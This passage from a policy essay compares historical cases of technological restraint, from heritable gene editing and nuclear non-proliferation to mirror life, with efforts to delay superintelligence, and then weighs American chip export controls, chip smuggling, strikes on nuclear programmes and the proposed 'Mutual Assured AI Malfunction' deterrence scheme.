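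A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime. When a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too, Russia's health ministry called it premature. There is no sign that he went ahead. Parents also had little to gain from editing. The fathers in He Jiankui's experiment had HIV, but clinics could already wash sperm to prevent infection, and couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually test embryos and choose a healthy one. The norm against implanting edited embryos may weaken as editing becomes safer. By the end of 2025, an American start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing.

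### The spread of nuclear weapons

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed at the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would have inspectors, and no state could veto punishment for violations. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, objected to losing its veto, and tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still argue about whether either side was sincere. The episode weakens the case for postponing an AI pause until one power dominates, because the United States dominated in 1946 and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up.

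Later efforts tried only to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. His upper figure implied more than one new nuclear state a year, but the number has grown by about one every twelve years. This gap does not measure what non-proliferation achieved, because Kennedy was campaigning for a test ban and describing what might happen if such efforts failed. He may also have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

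Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Other factors also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Plants that make bomb material are usually large, few and slow. West Germany and Japan had an American promise of protection as a substitute for a bomb, and the United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

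Non-proliferation has slowed the spread of nuclear weapons for more than half a century without stopping it. That counts as a success because the world can survive a tenth nuclear state. AI Impacts similarly argues that two nuclear power plants are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. A treaty that worked as well on superintelligence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has on nuclear weapons could still fail to prevent disaster.

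### Mirror life

The case most like superintelligence is mirror bacteria, which nobody has built. In living things, proteins are made of left-handed building blocks and DNA is right-handed. Chemists can make molecules with the opposite handedness, and a mirror bacterium would be made entirely of them. Immune systems, predators and most medicines depend on the shapes of ordinary molecules, so they might not work against it. If it leaked from a single laboratory, it could then spread through the biosphere largely unchecked.

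In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in *Science*, and in a 299-page technical report, that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Scientists had raised the same danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but funders paid for the research anyway. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) lists a $4 million American grant in 2019 to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, as well as Chinese and European support for related work. Researchers have since cut back or abandoned these projects, and the scientists behind the 2024 warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

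The rules are much weaker than the agreement among scientists. Several American funders have refused to fund work aimed at mirror life, while Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to a list of research that could be misused. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but by February 2026 no major scientific body had declared one. This disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a British biosecurity expert, who considers a ban on work aimed directly at mirror life a simple request. At the end of July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out any policy on mirror life.

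Mirror life still did not exist in mid-November, and Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated that scientists might be able to make it in ten to 30 years. The geneticist George Church is more worried. He said that "somebody who is sufficiently mischievous" could already start from published work (quoted in Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*). If most experts are right about the timing, the restraint has so far lasted two years during which nobody could have broken it. That start is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what will happen when a laboratory can build the first cell.

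Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist who develops synthetic organisms, is not convinced of the danger. He expects mirror bacteria to compete and survive poorly, and he doubts the value of raising the alarm so early, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade the immune system is less certain. Fady wants laboratories to test for immune evasion without making any part of an organism. That option is valuable, and AI has no equally clear equivalent, because the best way to find out what a more capable model can do is to build one.

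Giving up mirror organisms means losing little at present. Mirror molecules may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can produce them without a living cell. The disagreement is over which steps towards a mirror cell to allow. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would make such medicines easier to manufacture but would also remove a major obstacle to a mirror cell. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell. The problem is worse for AI developers, since every useful new model may also be a step towards a dangerous one.

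RAND published a strategy in July for preventing the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere". RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that governments can't take their usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing the harm, because the knowledge would spread once a living example existed. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, there are few reliable warning signs. Some scientists might go ahead because they dismiss the danger or think they can contain it, and a government might want a weapon. The strategy recommends working openly with China from the start, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

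### Valuable technologies that people left alone

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, has studied cases in which the rewards were larger. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies that people did not pursue because of harm to others, even though they could have expected to gain substantially. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has examined three of these cases.

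Geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost about a thousandth of that. But climate scientists and environmental groups have blocked even small experiments, and opponents then cite the lack of evidence that it is safe. Many countries have also restricted nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought COVID vaccines more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one for a COVID vaccine until several had been approved.

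In all three cases, people who did not expect to profit could say no. An ethics board that approves a trial takes the blame if a volunteer dies but gets little credit if the trial saves thousands of lives, so it has strong reason to be cautious. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission might not have survived the scandal. Restrictions also made the technologies less attractive over time. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when rules and protests slowed construction, and engineers learned more slowly as a result.

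Scientists had particular influence while a field was young, but so did individual dissenters. Researchers largely avoided geoengineering for about three decades. Then in 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. But nobody has yet used geoengineering to cool the planet, so a technology need not be used as soon as researchers stop avoiding it.

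These examples may make restraint look stronger than it was, because most of the benefits would have gone to people other than those who held back. Getting COVID vaccines a month earlier could have saved many lives without earning Pfizer much more money. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and says that any one actor might have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. The estimates of total value are also rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the cost of forgoing challenge trials during the pandemic at $1 trillion to $10 trillion, while the group's longer account gives only a figure of billions or trillions.

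### When inspections help an enemy

Where rivals do want a technology, each needs to know whether the others are cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows why states often refuse the inspections that could reveal this. Inspectors who can prove that a military base contains no forbidden weapons also learn how to attack the base.

In their model, one state (call it the builder) could arm in secret, and another (the monitor) could respond with force or with arms of its own. The builder keeps an agreement not to arm if

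δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here τ is the chance that the monitor detects cheating in a given period, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in that period, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is the builder's gain if it arms successfully instead of facing punishment. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict, and the monitor can offer some of it to the builder as a reward. δ is again the weight each side gives to the next period. The left-hand side is the reward the builder risks losing, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

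As an invented example, suppose the two states are quarrelling over something worth 100. A conflict would destroy 20 and leave the monitor with 45 and the builder with 35, but a newly armed builder could get 75. Then S is 20 and G is 40. If each period is a month, δ is 0.99, λ is 5 percent and k is 0.1, the monitor needs about a 5 percent chance of detecting cheating each month. If the builder could arm twice as fast, the monitor would need about an 11 percent chance.

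If inspections had no other effect, the two states could always find a deal, even if one of them could arm very quickly. But if the inspectors also learn where the builder is weak, the monitor would do better in a conflict. With the same numbers, no agreement can satisfy both sides once the value the monitor expects from attacking rises from 45 to more than about 63. The monitor would rather use what it has learned, and the builder knows this, so it keeps the inspectors out.

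Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, years before the 2003 war, but it continued to obstruct inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the offices of his Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the Special Security Office protected his life as well as hiding Iraq's weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear thorough inspections. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

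States are better at limiting weapons when they can check compliance from outside. In 1922 the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships, and the limits held until the mid-1930s, when political changes in Germany and Japan led those countries to abandon them. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. The same governments failed to limit aircraft and armies. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and only intrusive inspections could have shown which it was making. Britain refused such inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. During the Cold War, an attempt to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972 because each side could by then count the other's silos by satellite.

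Better inspection methods can help too. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors access to a single production facility, where a sensor could recognize a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections, mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

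Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is significant. But agreement is still possible. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, rivals have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

AI probably falls between the two extremes. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't see what its chips are computing, so inspectors would need some access inside. Most large data centres belong to civilian companies and hold fewer military secrets than a missile factory, but that will change if armies and intelligence agencies run more of their work on the same chips. Inspectors might also steal a model's parameters or learn where to aim a cyberattack. A neutral inspection body could limit its reports to whether a site was complying, but each side would have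 to trust that the other hadn't planted spies in it.

### The record in one table

| Case | Who held back | What they gave up | How others could see cheating | How long it held | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists worldwide | Some experiments | Published results | 7 months | Scientists agreed on precautions |
| Gain-of-function funding | Laboratories with US grants | About 20 projects, half of them later exempt | Grant records | 3 years | Case-by-case review replaced it |
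| Germ weapons | Most states, but not the Soviet Union | A weapon few armies valued | Accidents and defectors | Since 1975, with a Soviet breach until about 1992 | Low military value, revulsion |
| Heritable genome editing | Nearly all scientists able to do it | Fame, some medical benefit | Births, talkative colleagues | One publicly confirmed breach, in 2018 | Revulsion, prison, embryo testing |
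| Baruch Plan | Nobody | The US would have lost its monopoly | International inspectors | Never began | Distrust over who would disarm first |
| Nuclear weapons | Most states that considered them | A deterrent of their own | Inspections, satellites, test explosions | Since 1970, with a few new nuclear states | Scarce material, allies' protection, pressure |
| Large warships | Five naval powers | Some battleships | Spies and newspapers | 1922 to the mid-1930s | Germany and Japan abandoned the limits |
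| Mirror life | Scientists and some funders | A research goal | Few warning signs | Since December 2024 | Nobody can build it yet |
| Geoengineering | Scientists and governments | Up to $10 trillion a year, spread worldwide | Large-scale spraying would be obvious | Research until 2006, use until now | Opposition from scientists and activists |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | Billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year | Power plants are hard to hide | Decades | Accidents, local protests, costly rules |
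| Challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | Faster vaccines | Trials need approval | Since the 1970s, with exceptions | Boards fear blame |

### Cases that a list like this leaves out

To know how often restraint works, one has to count the failures as well as the successes. In 1899 the European powers agreed not to use shells that spread poison gas, but both sides used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. In 1949 scientists advising the American government recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered it anyway three months later, and both superpowers had tested one by the end of 1955. Moral objections did little to delay rivals who believed that a weapon might decide a war.

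Counting technologies that nobody wanted much would exaggerate how often technologies have been held back. AI Impacts lists airships among the plausible cases it has not investigated, but airlines had little use for airships once they had good aeroplanes. Maas warns about forgotten projects, and leaving those out would make the count too low. Nobody knows which error is larger.

Nuclear weapons provide a better sample because historians have tried to count every country that considered them. Maas puts the number of such programmes at roughly 31 to 38, and nine states, about a quarter of that number, have the weapons now. Even this probably exaggerates restraint, since some governments only discussed the idea. The comparison between warships and aircraft may be the most informative. The same governments negotiated over both in the same years, so differences in political will between countries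 cannot explain why the warship agreement lasted over a decade and the aircraft agreement never began.

### How AI compares

Restraint lasted longest where each actor had little to gain by going ahead. Most armies could do without anthrax, and no drug company needed challenge trials to make money. AI companies, by contrast, already earn a great deal from each new model, and AI Impacts expects the benefits of AI to be easier for a company to keep than those of nuclear power or geoengineering. Mirror life differs from AI mainly because scientists raised the alarm before there was an industry to object, which is no longer possible for AI.

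AI development is only moderately visible. Battleships and nuclear plants were easy to recognise even while they were being built. A data centre is easy to find, but one that is training a dangerous model may look much like one that is updating a search engine. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that the powers of the 1920s could have banned all motor vehicles, military and civilian, which would have been easy to check but very expensive. A limit on all large training runs, whatever their purpose, is a milder version of the same idea.

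The factor most favorable to holding back AI is its small number of suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, which gives governments a point of control much like the one bomb material gave them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposed treaty on this control. The advantage is temporary, because AI researchers have halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and physicists cannot do the same with the plutonium in a bomb.

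Moral revulsion has kept nearly all scientists away from heritable human gene editing, but few people feel it toward AI. Millions of people use AI at work every day, and its engineers are proud of what they build. Geoengineering shows that a taboo can hold back research while a field is small, but many thousands of people have already built careers on AI. A taboo against superintelligence alone might be more realistic, but people would have to recognize what it forbids, and a model that is slightly too capable is much harder to define than an edited baby.

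Substitutes made it easier to hold back in several cases. Couples could test embryos instead of editing them, allies of the United States could rely on its nuclear weapons instead of building their own, and chemists can make mirror medicines without mirror bacteria. Superintelligence has substitutes for some purposes but not others. A company could probably sell specialized systems for medicine or engineering without building a superintelligence, and existing models would remain useful during a halt. But a government that wants superintelligence to dominate its rivals has no substitute. It might accept a guarantee that nobody else will get one either, though the Soviet Union did not trust such an offer when Baruch made it in 1946.

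## Time gained by export controls, sabotage and preventive strikes

A government that cannot persuade a rival to hold back can try to slow it down by denying it materials, sabotaging its equipment or bombing its buildings. How much time this gains depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a rival's weapons programme has six years of work left and an attack adds three more. If the rival keeps working at the same pace, it finishes in nine years. If the attack alarms it into working twice as fast, it finishes in four and a half years, a year and a half sooner than it would have without the attack. In this example, the attack gains time only if the rival's pace rises by less than half.

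### Four years of chip controls

American controls on AI chips are the longest-running attempt to hold back a rival's AI by coercion. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and a year later it widened the rules. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. China imported almost $18 billion worth, with the computing power of roughly 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well, but relented in July. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that Chinese regulators then barred companies from buying the chip, ostensibly to promote domestic ones.

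President Trump relaxed the controls further in December 2025, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which is stronger than the H20 but two generations behind Nvidia's best. One of the conditions limits sales to China to half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). By 11 May 2026 the department had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with links to China. The companies had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

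Few of these chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing has approved only small imports. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

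Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia's chips abroad. The 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether that included renting out the chips' computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, says its November 2026 rule on rented computing power will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits. The rule also requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

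The rental route therefore stayed open for about three years. There is no direct evidence of what tight controls would achieve, because all the controls so far have been leaky.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, roughly a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimate combines two calculations. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 were diverted. Epoch AI lowered this figure to allow for false claims and intercepted chips, then raised it to about 530,000 because prosecutors and journalists probably notice only about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each sold, which gave about 700,000.

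The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based it partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Customs records provide some independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Smuggling also seems to be growing, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had suggested about 140,000 chips for 2024.

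Newer evidence comes from the models. Before training a model, software fills it with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on the chip. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy, in six open-weight models that four Chinese developers released from April 2026 onwards. Earlier models from the same developers had traces of the older Hopper chips. The method can't show where the Blackwell chips were, and Chinese companies could apparently rent them abroad legally at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

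Prices in China suggest that the export controls still limit the supply of chips. By the end of October, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200 chips, around three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if smugglers and Chinese factories could meet demand, although Beijing's own import restrictions must also have raised the price.

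Chinese factories are far from meeting it. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei's output is already tiny beside Nvidia's, and without foreign memory it could shrink to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028. One of Huawei's data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre.

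### Four months behind

Despite all this, Chinese models are not far behind. Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models, and Chinese developers make many of the best. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the most capable closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier figure was three months. The gap is wider on cyber tasks, at four to seven months according to the UK's AI Security Institute and six to seven according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's comparison was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

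Researchers calculate such a lag by finding the earliest closed model that scored at least as well as a new open-weight model and counting the months between the two. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a programmer's analysis, shows that this method doesn't measure how long an open-weight developer would need to reach the best closed model's current score. In June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

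Public tests may also make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be seven or eight months. Some of the difference might arise because private testers run open-weight models through outside companies that serve them badly.

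None of these figures measures how much the controls delayed Chinese developers. They measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, whereas measuring the delay would require comparing Chinese models with those the same developers would have built without controls, which nobody can observe. If they would have trailed by four months anyway, the controls gained no time. If they would have drawn level, the controls gained four months, and if they would have taken the lead, more than four. Chinese developers may even have learned to use scarce chips so efficiently that the controls helped them.

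China's chip shortage alone might put it roughly 19 months behind the United States, using Carlsmith's rule of thumb that methods become twice as efficient about every eight months. ChinaTalk estimates with 90 percent confidence that China has access to between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents. On its central figure of 2.8 million, the United States has about five times as much, a gap that would take a little over two doublings in efficiency to make up. The measured lags are much shorter than 19 months.

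Part of the explanation is probably that following is easier than leading. Chinese developers can read published methods, copy ideas that have already worked, and train on American models' answers. A single training run uses only a small part of a country's chips, so a shortage may limit how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits the training run itself. If American developers stopped, their Chinese rivals might reach today's frontier within months. After that they would have no one to copy, and the chip shortage would slow them more.

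The bigger limitation for prevention is that delaying China does not by itself delay superintelligence worldwide. If American companies build it when they would have anyway, the controls have affected who builds it but not when. The controls can contribute to a worldwide delay only if those in the lead use their advantage to slow down, which is why Amodei paired his call for slower development with tighter controls.

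### Do the controls work or backfire?

Supporters think the controls are working and should be tighter. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that Washington should keep the controls. The Hudson Institute, another supporter, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026. Chinese executives seem to agree that the controls matter. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. ChinaTalk's estimate that this rule will add six months to the US lead is one of the few attempts to measure how much the controls slow China down, rather than how far behind it is, but it is a forecast.

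Opponents reply that the controls have given China a protected market in which to build its own chip industry. Jensen Huang, who was Nvidia's chief executive until November, argued for years that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. *Escape Velocity*, by the industry analyst firm Futurum, calculates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.7 billion at the end of 2025. It forecasts that China's AI chips will be free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028.

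These two sets of figures are compatible. Huawei's sales can grow fourteenfold and still be a small fraction of Nvidia's, and revenue in a market with few alternatives is weak evidence of chip quality. Heavy spending can also fail to make up for missing equipment. The United States and its allies restrict both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names the equipment restrictions as one of the two main obstacles, along with poor software.

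A delay at DeepSeek shows how hard it is to separate the effects of export controls from those of China's drive for self-sufficiency. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. The controls caused the delay if DeepSeek used those chips because it could not get enough from Nvidia, but the drive for self-sufficiency caused it if DeepSeek used them because officials wanted it to. Beijing made domestic chips a national goal in 2015, before the controls, which have since strengthened that drive.

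Beijing refused to admit most of the H200s, which is the best evidence of how it reacted to the controls. If it had only wanted to catch up quickly, it would have taken every chip on offer. Chinese officials apparently accept slower progress now so that Washington cannot cut them off later, and each reversal of American policy has given them more reason to. China also retaliated by cutting off exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to restore those supplies. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry again promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

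Export controls have probably gained some time, most likely months, while making China want independence more. This tactical delay could last into the 2030s if Epoch AI is right about Chinese memory chips, or end within two years if Futurum is right.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has openly attacked a frontier developer's data centres to hold back AI, so the evidence about force comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite the raid as a success, because Iraq never got a bomb.

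Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects, according to "Revisiting Osirak" (2011), a study of new Iraqi sources by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer. Before the raid, Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, without a firm plan or a dedicated programme. The reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material, and French engineers and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme. Iraqi scientists had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor, which was harder and slower, and they wasted a lot of effort. Even so, they were close to being able to build a weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it stopped them.

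The raid therefore slowed each step and made the government more determined. It also led Iraq to move the work to places foreigners could not see. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites throughout the 1980s and missed most of the secret programme.

Other strikes provoked less of a response. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and there is no sign that Syria tried again before its civil war began in 2011. Syria had depended heavily on foreign help, so it may have been unable to start over.

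A handful of famous raids can be misleading evidence because governments don't choose their targets at random. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. States were more likely to attack or consider it if they had recently fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. A government in these conditions is also likely to want the bomb badly. If it keeps trying to build one after a strike, it might have tried just as hard without the strike.

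Sabotage carries less risk of war, but its results are harder to measure. In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, which have never admitted to it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. Obama administration officials estimated that the wider sabotage campaign had set Iran back 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher in London, concluded in 2013 that the worm had done little to slow enrichment and might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that its engineers could fix.

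If the officials were right, the sabotage gained time that diplomats later used to negotiate the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment. Iran expanded its nuclear work again after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined in on 22 June. Officials soon gave very different estimates of the delay:

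| Who | Estimate after the June 2025 strikes |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early assessment | A few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Iran could enrich some uranium again within months |
| Pentagon spokesman, in July | One to two years |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Many years |

Some of these officials had reasons to give a high figure, and the leaked assessment was preliminary and made within days. The estimates also measured different things. A country can restart a few centrifuges long before it can rebuild a whole industry, and it might not need the industry to make one bomb. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors could no longer say where the uranium was, because Iran had suspended cooperation with them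 in July.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, for reasons that went beyond the nuclear programme. By April there was a crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, which Epoch AI thought could slow data centre construction and disrupt AI investment from the Gulf. Any time the bombing gained came with two wars in under a year, and it left outsiders knowing much less about the programme.

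Destroying a data centre would probably gain less time than destroying a nuclear plant. xAI says that it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas nuclear plants take years. The engineers, the published methods and any copies of trained models stored elsewhere would also survive the attack. But very few factories make the chips, and a country that could not buy replacements might take years to recover.

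### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

A threat that works gains time without being carried out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using such threats to hold back the race for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

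Hendrycks and colleagues, like Katzke and Futerman, argue that a project to build superintelligence threatens rival states whether or not its makers keep control of it. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage it, through anything from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects such sabotage will not openly bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading powers are already approaching this situation, and that governments should try to make it stable by telling each other in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

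For this to hold back AI, several things have to be true:

- Rivals can tell when a project is becoming dangerous.
- They can do enough damage to stop it.
- They can do so before the project gives its owner a way to defend itself.
- Both sides have roughly the same idea of what would provoke an attack.

The size of the prize makes these conditions demanding. Let G be what a state would gain by a successful bid for dominance, L what it would lose if rivals sabotaged the bid, and q the chance that the sabotage works. The bid isn't worth making if qL > (1 − q)G, or

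q > G/(G + L).

If dominance is worth ten times the value of the lost data centres, sabotage has to work at least 91 percent of the time to deter a bid for it. If a failed bid might also lead to a war as bad as victory is good, 50 percent is enough. The risk of escalation therefore makes the threat both a stronger deterrent and more dangerous.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention two precedents for preventive action. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These examples show that frightened people contemplate such attacks, but in both cases the United States held back, and the Soviet Union and China built nuclear weapons.

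### Is the threat credible?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that threatening to attack a rival's AI sites would be ineffective and unsafe. He argues that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that expected an attack might also speed up its AI development, hoping to have a superintelligence to protect it before the attack came.

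A preventive strike is less likely to succeed when it must disable more sites. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each site and must disable all of them, it succeeds 60 percent of the time with ten sites and less than 1 percent of the time with a hundred. For now, only a few data centres are large enough for a frontier training run, so an attacker could ignore the rest. That would change if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites, and the threat of attack would encourage them to do so.

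Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM relies on striking first, and each side has to watch the other constantly for signs that it is time to strike. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

In "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence has never required perfect information. Spies can watch large data centres and recruit people who work in them. Rivals can also agree on clearer warning lines, such as a project in which AI systems improve AI with no humans involved. The threat of sabotage doesn't have to be certain to make a government hesitate, and states would have a motive to sabotage each other even without a written doctrine.

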